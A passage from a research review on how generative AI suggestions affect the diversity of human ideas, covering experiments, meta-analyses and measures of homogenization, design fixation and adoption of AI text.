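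The experiments differed in several ways at once, as the table shows.

| Experiment | Task | What people with AI had | What the comparison group had | Effect on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi and Hauser | Write a short story | Up to five plots from GPT-4 | Nothing | Less varied |
| Lee and Chung, reanalysed by Meincke and others | Think of a gift, a toy or a new use for an item | ChatGPT | Nothing, or a web search | Less varied in 37 of 45 comparisons |
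| Anderson and others | Generate ideas | ChatGPT | Another creativity tool | Less varied |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Find an unusual use for an object | Short ideas from GPT-3.5 and from people | Short ideas from people | More varied with high exposure |

Ashkinaze and colleagues stress that their participants only saw AI ideas, whereas people in most other studies actively worked with a model. Active use may well narrow ideas more. Lee and Chung's participants could ask the model for similar things and submit its answers, and when Jo and Raghavan let people prompt and edit freely, stories written for an originality reward became more alike on most measures. But Doshi and Hauser's writers did little more than press a button, and their stories still became more similar even though they couldn't steer the model or paste its text. Passive exposure alone therefore does not explain why Ashkinaze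 and colleagues found the opposite.

Collecting only one idea per person does not explain the difference either, because Doshi and Hauser collected one story per writer and Lee and Chung collected one idea per participant. It does mean that these experiments cannot show whether AI helped each person produce more ideas or cover more categories. Someone whose first idea resembles everyone else's might have reached an unusual one by the tenth.

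The open-ended task may account for part of the difference. A tyre has many possible uses, and de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, find weaker homogenization in tests of this kind than in tasks with more constraints. However, they still find some homogenization in these tests, and Doshi and Hauser's task was also fairly open, since writers could invent any adventure within the assigned setting.

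The most convincing explanation is that people in the control condition read six human ideas before offering one of their own. Kohn and Smith's experiments had already shown that reading other people's typical ideas can narrow the range of ideas a person explores. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that participants were converging on one another's ideas and that the AI ideas interrupted this. If so, their experiment shows that a mixture of human and AI examples reduces the variety of ideas less than human examples alone, but not that AI ideas increase variety compared with seeing no examples.

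This account fits less well with how Ashkinaze and colleagues calculated the trend over time. They compared people at the same position in different chains, who had not read one another's ideas. The fall in variety therefore means that ideas in separate chains became more similar, perhaps as everyday suggestions replaced the ones that had started each chain. Copying within a chain could contribute to this, but the trend does not measure it directly.

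The form of the suggestions may also have mattered. A five-word suggestion for using a shoe leaves the reader much more to work out than a complete plot or a named toy. Testing these explanations would take an experiment with at least four groups doing the same task: people who see no examples, only human examples, only AI examples of the same length, or a mixture of human and AI examples.

### The choice of comparison

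The same set of AI-assisted ideas can look uniform or varied depending on what the researcher compares it with. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ideas on some task have a mean similarity of 0.30 when people work alone, 0.33 when they search the web, 0.40 when they read ideas from an AI and 0.45 when they read one another's ideas. A researcher who compared the AI group with people working alone or searching the web could correctly report that AI homogenizes ideas, while one who compared it with people reading one another's ideas could correctly report that AI diversifies them.

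A comparison with people working alone measures the total effect of adding AI. This is the right comparison for a company whose employees would otherwise list ideas on their own. A comparison with web search is closer to ordinary office work, where few people develop ideas without looking anything up. It also helps to separate the effect of AI from the effect of outside information. Two people who search the web for gift ideas may open different pages and take different things from them, whereas ChatGPT may give both nearly the same finished answer.

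Comparing AI with another person tests whether AI is a better or worse partner. A 2026 experiment at Penn State compared 68 pairs of people with 72 pairs made up of one person and an AI. This comparison is useful to a manager deciding whether to replace one member of a pair with AI, but it does not show whether either kind of pair does better than people working alone. Testing that would require a third group of people who work alone, with their lists combined two at a time to form nominal pairs.

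The human pairs also have more contributors. The 68 human pairs contain 136 people, each with their own memories and habits, while the 72 mixed pairs contain 72 people and one model if the same model takes part in all of them. A mixed pair could therefore cover more categories than a human pair even if the mixed pairs together covered fewer, just as individual lists can become more varied while the pool becomes less varied.

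What people believe about their partner can affect how many ideas they produce. In the 2022 experiment *Electronic Brainstorming With a Chatbot Partner*, participants who thought they were brainstorming with a chatbot produced about four more ideas (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 5.9) than those who thought their partner was a person. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they worried about being judged, although the researchers had expected people to worry less with a machine. A study that compares an openly artificial partner with a human one therefore measures the combined effect of the label and the partner's ideas.

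Some studies compare people's ideas with ideas that a model wrote on its own. Terwiesch and colleagues compared ideas for products for college students that would cost less than $50. The 200 ideas from students had a mean similarity of 0.221, while GPT-4's ideas had a mean similarity of 0.414 without examples in the request and 0.428 with them. When the researchers had a language model rewrite all the ideas, 80% to 90% of the gap remained, so the difference was mostly in the products rather than the wording. This helps explain why people who rely on a model produce similar ideas, but it overstates the effect on people who read suggestions and then think for themselves.

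Terwiesch and colleagues also offer some evidence on how valuable the missing variety is. Potential customers rated the products, and GPT-4's ideas were seven times as likely as the students' to rank in the top 10% for purchase intent. The more a student's idea differed from the nearest AI idea, the less people wanted to buy it. Students and GPT-4 produced the same number of ideas that scored above the median on both purchase intent and novelty. Many of the ideas that only people had were therefore unusual but commercially weak, which suggests that losing diversity does not always mean losing value. A company looking for one exceptional product may still have reason to worry, because an area where ideas are weak on average can still contain an excellent one.

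*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that in most research on homogenization, a person is in charge and uses AI as an assistant. The results of that research may not apply when the AI does most of the work and a person steps in at one stage.

### Two meta-analyses

Two meta-analyses, which each combine the results of many studies into one estimate, found that AI makes different people's ideas more alike. Holzner and colleagues measured diversity and found that AI reduced it (g = −0.863). In their conference paper *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), de Rooij and Biskjaer measured similarity and found that AI increased it (d = 0.334).

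Both numbers are standardized differences. In its basic form, the calculation is

d = (mean with AI − mean without AI) / standard deviation,

where the standard deviation describes how much the scores vary within a group. Hedges' g is the same quantity with a small correction for small samples. With 100 people in each group, the correction changes the result by less than half a percent, so it cannot explain the gap between 0.33 and 0.86.

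If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.334 means that the average idea produced with AI is more similar to the rest of its pool than 63% of the ideas produced without AI are to theirs. For an effect of 0.863, it is 81%. Neither percentage is the share of ideas that a pool loses. A standardized difference can also be sizeable when the raw difference is tiny. In one dataset that Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed, similarity was 0.172 for people and 0.190 for GPT-3. This gap of 0.018 amounted to d = 0.38 because the scores varied little.

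The larger estimate rests on much less evidence. Holzner and colleagues searched for studies up to May 2025 and found 28 that met their criteria, but only four of these, with 1,017 participants, provided data on diversity. They yielded six effects:

- Two came from Doshi and Hauser's stories. Both involve the same group of unaided writers, so they are not independent of each other.
- Two came from a study of business ideas with 355 participants.
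- One came from a study of research proposals with 310 participants.
- One came from a study with 59 participants and 60 language models. As its title, *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, indicates, it compares stories by people with stories by models, which is a different question from what happens when people get help.

The experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues is among the 28 studies, but Holzner and colleagues used it only to compare the creativity of humans and AI. Their estimate for diversity therefore does not include the strongest contrary result.

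The six effects also disagree with one another. Holzner and colleagues attribute about 94% of the variation between them to real differences between studies and the rest to chance. In such cases a meta-analysis gives small studies almost as much weight as large ones. The weight of an effect is

1 / (v + τ²),

where v is the uncertainty due to the study's sample size and τ² is the variation between studies, here 0.310. With two groups of 100 people, v is about 0.02 and the weight is 3.03. With two groups of 25, v is about 0.08 and the weight is 2.56. The first study is four times as large but counts for only 18% more. Accordingly, each of the six effects received about a sixth of the total weight, and one extreme result could pull the average a long way. When Holzner and colleagues left out the most extreme one, the estimate shrank from −0.863 to −0.656. It remained clearly negative whichever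 effect they removed.

De Rooij and Biskjaer analyzed a larger set of 19 studies and 61 effects, from a search covering 2022 to early 2026. They used a three-level model, which separates chance variation, differences between results from the same study and differences between studies. This keeps a study that reports ten similar measures from counting as ten studies. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) adds that the analysis included only experiments that compared people using AI with people working alone. The studies also covered more kinds of task, including open-ended tests in which homogenization was weaker, and that alone would lower the average.

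For these reasons, 0.33 is the better guide to the typical size of the effect when people would otherwise work alone, but it averages over very different situations. Homogenization could be much greater in a team where everyone gets the same narrow problem and the same chatbot, as with the brick and the fan. A group that already shares its ideas could see less or none.

Holzner and colleagues also estimated the benefit to individual ideas. Across 21 effects and 2,798 participants, people with AI scored somewhat higher on measures of creativity than people without it (g = 0.273, 95% confidence interval 0.018 to 0.528). This average was less robust than the loss of diversity, despite drawing on more data, because removing any one of certain results made it statistically insignificant. The benefit appeared among laypeople but not among academic or business participants.

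The main experiments described here used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are now old models. Terwiesch and colleagues found that most of the later models they tested produced more varied pools of ideas than the original GPT-4, although no single model matched people. The size of the effect could therefore differ today.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Experiments control who uses AI, but their tasks are short and little depends on the result. De Rooij and Biskjaer therefore looked separately at studies that compared published essays and visual artworks from before and after AI tools became common. As Dolan reports, these studies showed a small but statistically significant loss of diversity. De Rooij and Biskjaer treat the finding as tentative because it comes from only a few studies.

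Before-and-after studies show what people do when they choose their own tools and care about the outcome. However, nobody assigned AI to these writers and artists at random, and the contributors, topics and text lengths may have changed between the two periods, among other things. Changes in length alone can produce most of an apparent trend, as they did in the Reddit comments that Liu and Shu re-examined. A good before-and-after study would check whether similarity was already rising before the tools appeared, and whether it rose less in places where few people used them.

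Before-and-after studies can also understate the effect of AI on the people who use it, because much of the later work is by people who don't. If 30% of writers use AI, both writers are users in only about 9% of all pairs of essays (0.3 × 0.3). Suppose AI raises the similarity within those pairs by 0.10 and leaves all other pairs unchanged. The mean similarity for the whole pool then rises by 0.009. If half the writers use AI, the same effect on each pair raises the mean by 0.025. Doubling the share of users would roughly quadruple the change in the mean.

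## Detecting fixation in one person's ideas

A person can be fixated on a suggestion even when the group's ideas have not become more alike. Suppose Ana and Ben each list six ways to improve a university. Ana first reads the suggestion "run a night bus", and all her ideas are about transportation. Ben first reads "open the library on Sundays", and all his ideas are about the library. Their lists have nothing in common, so a measure of similarity between people would not show that both stayed close to what they had read. To detect this, a researcher needs several ideas from each person, their order, and a record of what that person saw.

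### Signs of fixation

The most direct sign of fixation is a feature copied from the suggestion, as in the older studies of design fixation. But some features would have appeared anyway, such as the eyes that most cartoon characters have. One way to allow for this is to check whether Ana's ideas are closer to the night bus than the ideas of people who never saw that suggestion. What people copy also matters, because reusing the elements that make an example work would be closer to learning than to fixation. According to *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), designers who see a successful example tend to reproduce its look instead.

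Another sign, also seen in Kohn and Smith's experiments, is a list that covers few categories for its length, like Ana's six ideas in one category. A tight brief or limited knowledge may also produce a narrow list, so this sign too needs a comparison group.

The embedding distance between a person's first idea and each later one shows whether they move away from where they began. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024) used a related measure, the similarity between each idea in a later round and the most similar idea the same person had in earlier rounds. They chose this over the average similarity because a new idea is more likely to come from one earlier idea than from all of them.

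Asking people whether they felt stuck is less reliable, because people can copy without noticing. The question can also suggest an answer. *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (2025), a study of people designing office chairs with two AI tools, deliberately avoided the word "fixation" in its interviews.

### Sketching a chatbot avatar

The 2024 experiment by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues is the first detailed test of fixation with an AI image generator. They recruited 60 people with some experience in visual design, few of them professionals, and gave each 20 minutes to sketch as many avatars as possible for a kind, caring and intelligent chatbot. Everyone saw the same example, a friendly robot. A third worked with no further help, a third could search Google Images, and a third could use Midjourney, which produced four images for each written prompt.

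The researchers had identified 14 features of the example robot. Two raters who did not know the purpose of the experiment counted how many of them appeared in each sketch, and the fixation score was that number divided by 14. The raters also sorted all 277 sketches into 83 groups of similar designs, from which the researchers calculated two more scores:

- Variety was (number of groups a person's sketches fell into − 1) / (83 − 1). Someone whose sketches fell into five groups scored 4/82, or 0.05.
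- Originality was the share of the other 59 participants who had no sketch in the same group. If six others did, the sketch scored 1 − 6/59, or 0.90.

The originality score compares a sketch with other people's work, so it depends on what the rest of the pool produced. Only the fixation and variety scores concern one person's thinking.

The clearest effect was on copying. In a typical sketch, people copied an estimated 3.3 of the 14 features without help, 4.6 with image search and 4.9 with Midjourney. The evidence is very strong that Midjourney increased copying compared with no help, but not that it was worse than image search, because the difference between those two is a fraction of one feature and well within the margin of error.

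The other effects were weaker. People with Midjourney drew an estimated 19% fewer sketches than people without help, with a 76% probability that the true effect was a reduction. People with image search drew 39% fewer. Both tools took time away from drawing, and Midjourney was also slow to respond. After accounting for time spent sketching, the researchers found no sign that Midjourney reduced the number of sketches.

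Variety probably fell too (86%), but much of the drop occurred because people who made fewer sketches had fewer chances to reach a new group. Originality dropped from about 0.86 to 0.83, which Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call negligible. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people copied more from the example, but only weak evidence that they had fewer or less varied ideas.

Also, some of the copying may not have been fixation, because the robot's features included ordinary things such as eyes, arms and legs, rather than faults like those in Jansson and Smith's examples.

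### How prompts led back to the example

People using Midjourney stayed close to a robot they had already seen, even though the tool can draw almost anything, largely because of what they typed. The 20 people in this group wrote 117 prompts, averaging 3.5 words. Of these, 52 contained a word from the brief, such as "kind" or "caring", and 67 contained "robot", "chatbot" or "chatbox". Only 39 had neither. One participant began with "kind loving caring robot". Some said in interviews that they took words from the brief because they felt stuck.

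Midjourney returned what people asked for, and 206 of its 468 images showed humanoid robots similar to the example. Participants then drew what they saw, which one described as "kind of copy it and then tweak it a little bit". When the latest images shared more features with the example, the next sketch tended to as well (a correlation of 0.56 across 82 sketches). This doesn't prove that the images caused the copying, since someone already set on a robot would both ask for robots and draw them.

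The fixation score missed some cases. One participant typed "goddess", drew a woman's face, and then drew two more that closely resembled Midjourney's pictures. These sketches had little in common with the original example, a robot, so they scored low. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this "fixation displacement", because the person has moved away from the original example but become fixated on the AI's images. A study that measures only distance from the original example would count this as a success for AI, so it should also measure how close people's ideas are to the AI's suggestions.

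Other participants used the same tool to explore different ideas. One started with "dragon", then tried an Einstein-like robot, dropped both, and after eight rounds of images drew an abstract figure unlike the example.

### Later design studies

None of the later studies described here repeats the avatar experiment with its count of copied features. They change the task, the measures or the tool, and some reach more favorable conclusions about AI.

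The study closest in design is *GenAI and Search Tools in Design Education* (Xia, Qi and Jin, 2026). Forty-five industrial design students had 160 minutes to design a wooden toy that exercises older adults' thinking, using either no tool, the image-search site Pinterest, or Midjourney. Ten experts rated the results without knowing which tool each student had used. The Midjourney group scored lowest on usability and feasibility but highest on originality, even though its members revised their prompts less than the Pinterest group revised its searches and relied more on a single image. Each student handed in only one design, so the ratings cannot show how many directions a student considered.

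*The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* describes an experiment in which 192 students designed a poster to promote a rural county. Two of the four groups had an image generator at the ideation stage. Three design professionals rated these two groups' work 1.3 and 0.8 points higher for novelty, on a seven-point scale, than the work of students who had no AI at any stage. The two groups had the same help at that point, so the difference between their results gives some idea of how imprecise the estimates are. The paper attributes the gain to reduced fixation, citing analyses of screen recordings, and reports a similar benefit in a field experiment with professional designers and a newer generator.

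A person can score higher on novelty and still be fixated. They may get a striking image from a generator and then consider nothing else, and most of the students took only one design into the next stage. Judges can find a design original even when it stays very close to the one image that inspired it, which is roughly what Xia and colleagues observed. This may be why the avatar experiment and the later ones seem to disagree.

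Counting the machine's output creates a similar problem, because it measures how much material people produced with the tool, not how many different ideas they had themselves. In a test of *IdeaBlocks* (2025), an interface for exploring graphic designs, people generated an average of 123 images in 20 minutes, compared with 58 using a more ordinary interface.

In *Reviving Reflection-in-Action*, Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and Wadley (2026) tried to make fixation less likely. Nine design students prompted an image generator with text, a sketch, or a sketch with short tags. The researchers had the generator return rough pencil drawings for the two sketch versions, because rough drawings leave more for the designer to interpret. Students tended to produce more ideas when they prompted with a sketch alone, but the results for variety, originality and quality were inconclusive, and the students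 preferred text. The study had only nine participants and no condition without AI, so it cannot show whether rough images prevent fixation.

### Does the effect outlast the suggestions?

Kumar and colleagues tested whether suggestions still narrow people's thinking after they are taken away, using the alternate uses task with 460 online participants. In three two-minute practice rounds, one group had no help, a second saw seven ideas from the language model GPT-4o, and a third saw seven strategies from SCAMPER, a checklist of prompts such as "combine" or "adapt". Everyone then played the computer game Snake for a minute before listing uses for a new object without help.

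In the final round, people who had seen AI ideas did about as well as people who had worked alone, with no significant difference in originality, number of ideas or the variety of each person's list. The strategies group's ideas were less original than those of people who had worked alone (p = 0.009), and each person's list was less varied (p = 0.017), as it had already been during practice. The ideas of different people in this group also remained more alike.

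The lasting effect came from advice on how to think rather than from specific ideas. The design may partly explain this, since a suggested use for a tyre is little help with a bottle, while advice such as "combine it with something else" works for any object and may lead to similar answers each time. The test was therefore better suited to detecting a lasting habit of thought than fixation on a particular idea. It could also have missed a modest effect of the AI ideas, since the researchers planned for only a 70% chance of detecting a moderate one.

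Their second experiment gave 640 participants word puzzles with a single correct answer, such as finding the word that goes with "shelf", "log" and "worm" ("book"). People who practised with hints from the model later solved 10.6 percentage points fewer puzzles unaided than people who practised alone (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6). People who were given the model's answers did not differ significantly from the group that practised alone. These puzzles cannot measure variety, but the pattern is similar. Kumar and colleagues note that the guidance in both experiments took more effort to process, so its users may have been more tired by the end.

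Both experiments took about ten minutes per person. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) followed 61 university students for a month. On days 2 to 6, half used ChatGPT for two creative tasks a day while the others worked alone. Everyone worked unaided on days 1, 7 and 30. The table shows results from the alternate uses task, with day 4 as an example of a day with ChatGPT. The objects changed during the study, so the useful comparison is between the two groups on the same day.

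| | Day 1 | Day 4 | Day 7 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories per person, no ChatGPT | 5.9 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Categories per person, ChatGPT group | 6.8 | 9.8 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Similarity between people, no ChatGPT | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Similarity between people, ChatGPT group | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

ChatGPT users each covered more categories than the other group while they had the tool, but after they lost it, the two groups did not differ significantly on this measure on day 7 or day 30. After a month, however, the former ChatGPT users' ideas were still more alike than the other group's. Liu and colleagues conclude that homogenization persists, but their results give no sign of lasting fixation in individuals.

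The finding about similarity needs to be replicated. The day 30 test used only one object, a sponge. It took place in a follow-up survey after the laboratory week, so it is harder to rule out that some students used ChatGPT. The reported p-value of 0.001 or less may also be too low if the test counted pairs instead of people. Liu and colleagues describe the later answers as "AI-like", but they measured how similar the students' answers were to one another, not to ChatGPT's.

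The meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer also examined persistence, using the studies that gave people new creative tasks after they had worked with AI. People's ideas remained more similar in these later tasks. As Dolan reports, this analysis rests on a few studies, and de Rooij and Biskjaer call the evidence preliminary. Their search period covers both of the studies just described, so the meta-analysis may not independently confirm those findings. It also measures similarity between people rather than among one person's ideas.

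There is very little evidence on whether AI suggestions have a lasting effect on one person's range of ideas. The two experiments that measured this had 521 participants in total, and only the smaller one followed people beyond a single session. Neither found that ready-made ideas caused a lasting reduction in that range.

### Other explanations

Someone who stays close to a suggestion may simply be making less effort. Jo and Raghavan point out that participants with no incentive to do well may accept the first suggestion just to finish quickly. The design experiments show little sign of this. The three groups in the avatar experiment rated their workload similarly, and the students who had AI for the first stage of the poster task spent four to eight minutes longer on it than those who had none. Eye-tracking results are harder to interpret. *Evaluating the impact of AIGC-Supported design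 ideation on Designers' cognitive load* (2026) reports that designers' eyes followed shorter paths when they used AI and interprets this as a sign of a leaner search, but shorter paths could also mean that the designers searched more narrowly.

Reduced effort might still explain some after-effects. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people worked on reading problems. Those who started with AI and then lost it solved 76% of the later problems, compared with 89% for those who never had it, and they skipped more. But *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports no harm to performance immediately after people lost access to AI. Neither study involved generating ideas. In the first experiment by Kumar and colleagues, all three groups produced similar numbers of ideas in the final round, so giving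 up early does not explain why the strategies group had narrower lists.

People may also stop searching because they are satisfied with what they have, which can be reasonable. *Innovating with Generative AI* describes research on online design contests, where entries are better on average but much less original if designers can see the leading submissions. The avatar experiment had no quality ratings, so it cannot show whether the sketches closest to the example were worse avatars. To separate satisfaction from fixation, a researcher can ask the person for an idea as different as possible from the suggestion. Someone who was only satisfied should be able to produce one, while a fixated person will keep returning to the same features.

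Fixation on one's own first idea is the hardest explanation to rule out. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Leahy and others in which designers fixated on their own ideas. Expertise can also cause fixation. *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* describes chess studies in which most expert players chose a familiar five-move solution and overlooked an unfamiliar three-move one, often believing that they were still looking for something better. The participant who typed "goddess" may have been fixated on her own idea before Midjourney generated any images.

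*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) warns against assuming that AI is the main or only cause of fixation, and the results support this. People who searched Google Images copied nearly as much as people who used Midjourney. In Kumar and colleagues' practice rounds, people who saw seven AI ideas produced lists about as varied as those of people who saw none. AI could even reduce fixation, because people become attached to ideas they have worked hard on and may find it easier to abandon a picture that took seconds to generate.

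A direct test would have everyone write down a first idea, then show suggestions to a randomly chosen half and ask everyone for ten more ideas. If the people who saw suggestions stay as close to their first idea as the others do, they are fixated on their own idea. If their new ideas move away from the first one but stay close to the suggestions, the suggestions have replaced the first idea as the source of fixation. This design would not cover people who see suggestions before they have thought of anything, a situation in which *Timing Matters* (2025) reports fixation among writers.

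## Measuring how much people take from AI suggestions

One person may copy nearly all of an AI's suggestions, while another reads the same suggestions and writes something unrelated. Researchers measure how much people take from suggestions by counting the ones they accept, comparing their ideas with what the AI showed them, or tracing wording in the final text back to the AI. The same person can score high on one measure and zero on another.

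### Accepted, similar and reused

The acceptance rate is the number of suggestions a person takes divided by the number they see. A program with a copy button can record it exactly, but it is a poor guide to how much of the person's final list came from the AI. Suppose someone sees 30 suggestions, copies six and adds two ideas of their own. Their acceptance rate is 20%, but 75% of their list came from the AI. Someone else sees three suggestions, copies two and adds ten ideas of their own. Their acceptance rate is 67%, but 17% of their list came from the AI.

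Accepting a suggestion also doesn't mean agreeing with it. In *Reactive Writers*, a 2026 study of people writing with AI suggestions, many participants treated suggestions as template text to edit and tended to accept anything that didn't contradict their views. Conversely, someone can take an idea from a suggestion but type it in their own words, which the program records as a rejection.

A similarity score can catch reworded ideas. Ashkinaze and colleagues defined adoption as

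max cos(x, sⱼ),

where x is the embedding of the person's idea and the sⱼ are the embeddings of the AI ideas that person saw. Like Kumar and colleagues, they used the maximum rather than the average. If an idea has similarities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 to four suggestions, the average is only 0.3, which would hide the likely source.

However, a high score may be a coincidence, since many people would think of composting without help. The maximum also tends to rise with the number of suggestions. If each suggestion has a 10% chance of resembling someone's idea by accident, the chance of at least one match is 19% with two suggestions and 47% with six. People who see more AI ideas can therefore appear to adopt more even if the ideas don't influence them. One remedy is to score each idea against an equal number of suggestions that the person did not see, and subtract that score from the original.

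Jo and Raghavan traced the text itself. Their program breaks the final text into every possible sequence of n consecutive words and looks for each sequence in the AI's responses. If it finds a match, it goes to the earliest response that contains the sequence and checks the request that produced it. A sequence that the writer had already typed in that request counts as the writer's own. The adoption score is

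A = sequences traceable to the AI / all sequences in the final text.

The score depends on the choice of n. A twelve-word sentence contains ten sequences of three words. If a writer copies the sentence and changes the sixth word, seven of the ten sequences still match, so the score is 70%. The same sentence contains only three sequences of ten words, all of which include the sixth word, so the score is zero. Jo and Raghavan used ten-word sequences for stories of 250 to 350 words and three-word sequences for the much shorter product pitches.

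To check for paraphrasing, they also compared sentence embeddings and counted a similarity of at least 0.85 as a match. The different versions of the score agreed closely, with correlations of at least 0.94 for the stories and 0.89 for the pitches. But a writer who borrowed a plot twist and wrote every sentence from scratch could still score zero. The pitch scores may also be slightly too high, because a short phrase such as "5x optical zoom" could come from the product description that every writer received, though the main conclusions were the same with ten-word sequences.

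The table shows how the measures would treat four people who see the suggestion "sell bruised fruit in cheap mixed boxes".

| What the person does | Accepted? | Similarity | Traceable text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the suggestion | Yes | High | All |
| Rewords it as "offer damaged fruit at a discount" | No | High | None |
| Had already thought of discounting damaged fruit, and writes that | No | High | None |
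| Thinks about bruised fruit and writes "teach people to make jam" | No | Lower | None |

None of the measures can distinguish the second person from the third, because that would require a record of what people had in mind before they saw the suggestion.

### Brainstorming about food waste

*Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model*, published in November 2025, measured acceptance of AI suggestions in an ordinary brainstorming task. Seventy-five people, nearly all of them informatics students, had ten minutes to list ways to reduce food waste. Thirty-eight worked alone. The other 37 could click a button for three ideas from GPT-3.5, each at most 20 words long, and copy any they liked onto their list. They could do this as often as they wanted but had to do it at least once.

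People with AI made 206 requests and copied 177 suggestions. At three suggestions per request, they saw 618, so the acceptance rate was about 29%. This rate is calculated from the totals, so people who made many requests count for more. On average, each person saw about 17 suggestions and copied 4.8 of them. People with AI wrote a median of four ideas themselves, so the AI supplied roughly half of a typical list even though people passed over most of its suggestions.

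People working alone wrote a median of five ideas (p = 0.015 for the difference). With copied suggestions included, however, the lists made with AI were longer (a median of seven ideas against five) and covered more categories (five against three). The AI seems to have broadened the lists by adding to them rather than by stimulating people's thinking, because the ideas people wrote themselves did not cover significantly more categories or receive better ratings. Participants who reported feeling more inspired had longer combined lists but did not write more ideas of their own.

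Everyone then chose up to four favorite ideas, and five judges rated them from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI. The shortlists from the AI group scored higher on novelty (a mean of 3.4 against 2.9) and value (a median of 4.9 against 4.4). The AI's ideas scored higher than the ones people wrote, with medians of 4.0 against 2.8 for novelty and 5.2 against 4.6 for value.

The paper reports that 59 of the 283 shortlisted ideas (20.8%) came from the AI. This percentage understates the AI's influence because the total includes ideas shortlisted by people who had no AI. The 37 people with AI could shortlist at most 148 ideas and the other 38 at most 152, so the AI group must have shortlisted between 131 and 148. The AI therefore supplied between 40% and 45% of that group's shortlisted ideas. Four people shortlisted none of their own ideas.

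Working with AI made no significant difference to the mental load people reported on a standard questionnaire, either overall or on any of its six scales. The paper attributes this to people shifting their effort from generating ideas to selecting them. One participant described the session as "less Brainstorming, more likely a reading task". People who requested more suggestions also tended to write fewer ideas (a correlation of −0.42).

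On this basis, the paper distinguishes harmful loafing from "smart loafing", the sensible saving of effort. The distinction is useful, and people may plausibly have shifted their effort, since reading 17 suggestions takes time and they wrote only about one idea fewer. But some participants admitted they had become lazy or saw no need to make an effort, so ordinary loafing probably played a part too.

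The evidence that total effort stayed the same is weak. With 75 people, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a moderate change in mental load. The drop in people's own ideas, at 0.58 standard deviations, was also below that threshold, and the paper advises caution about it as well. An earlier experiment in the same line of research, Memmert, Mies and Bittner (2024), also titled *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model*, tested 58 people with a GPT-4 version of the app. AI support increased the number of ideas among people who had scored low on a creativity test beforehand, so the average effect may hide differences between people.

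Better shortlists do not prove that it was sensible to save effort. The experiment did not test the AI working alone, so it cannot show how much the people added. It also did not measure whether the 37 people copied similar ideas, which would matter to an organisation that planned to combine their lists.

The AI may also affect how responsible people feel for the ideas. Nobody in the AI group claimed full responsibility for their complete list, and only six did for their shortlist. People felt less responsible when more of the list came from the AI. This could matter if participants later have to defend the ideas or carry them out.

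### What happens when originality pays

In most experiments, people have little to gain by departing from the AI's suggestions. Jo and Raghavan tested whether a reward for originality changes how much people take from the AI. They asked 200 people to write a short story and another 400 to write a pitch for a digital camera. Half of each group had access to GPT-5 mini and had to use it at least once.

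Both studies are about writing, and the story study is especially weak evidence about brainstorming. The story writers first had up to five minutes to outline their plot, and Jo and Raghavan deliberately withheld the AI then. Its adoption scores therefore measure how much people relied on AI to write up a story they had already planned. The pitch writers had no separate brainstorming phase, but the product and its features were fixed.

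Among people with AI, 91% of the story writers and 83% of the pitch writers asked for at least one complete draft. Most people then either kept a lot of the AI's text or used very little of it, so an average adoption score would describe hardly anyone.

In each study, Jo and Raghavan told a random half of the participants that they were competing against thousands of others and that the most original entries would earn a bonus. The other half could earn a bonus by meeting a standard of technical quality. Among pitch writers with AI, the median adoption score was 0.67 with the originality reward and 0.87 with the quality reward. Adoption was also lower among story writers rewarded for originality.

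Pitches written with AI were more varied under the originality reward on six of the seven embedding models. Most of the differences for stories were in the same direction but not significant, perhaps because that study was half the size. The AI's first drafts for different people were much more alike than texts people wrote without AI. On the four embedding models aimed mainly at content, the final pitches kept 49% to 68% of this extra similarity under the quality reward, but only 15% to 19% under the originality reward. These percentages have margins of error of roughly 20 to 25 points, so they indicate the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

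The gain seems to have come mostly from people's own editing. Story writers rewarded for originality spent up to 50% more time writing prompts without a proportional gain in variety, whereas the pitch writers put little extra effort into prompting and gained much more. Light adopters in the story study also used the AI, averaging just under three prompts each. They were more likely than heavy adopters to ask for full drafts but made fewer follow-up requests.

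Jo and Raghavan also split the AI users at the median adoption score and compared each half with people who wrote alone. Among story writers rewarded for originality, the heavy adopters' stories were significantly more alike than the unaided ones on four of the seven embedding models, and the light adopters' stories on none. But among pitch writers rewarded for quality, even the light adopters' texts were more alike on five models. Adoption was so high in that study that a "light" adopter could still have taken much of the text from the AI. These comparisons are only descriptive, because people chose how much to adopt.

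Texts written for originality scored modestly lower on technical quality. A language model scored all the texts using the criteria given to the participants, which were organisation and grammar for the stories and accuracy and clarity for the pitches. On a sample of 40 stories, its scores agreed well with a human rater's (a correlation of 0.87). The lower scores do not fully explain the greater variety, because pitches written for originality were still more varied than others with the same quality score, at every score from 5 to 8, the maximum. Nobody rated how much readers enjoyed the texts, so a more original story may have been better despite a slightly untidy structure.

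Experience with AI did not help people use it more selectively. Heavy adopters rated their familiarity with AI for writing higher than light adopters did on a scale from 0 to 4 (1.84 vs. 1.26 in the story study and 2.14 vs. 1.68 in the pitch study), but their prompts were not noticeably more sophisticated. Jo and Raghavan suggest that familiarity leads to trust, though people who find writing difficult may have used AI more both before and during the experiment.

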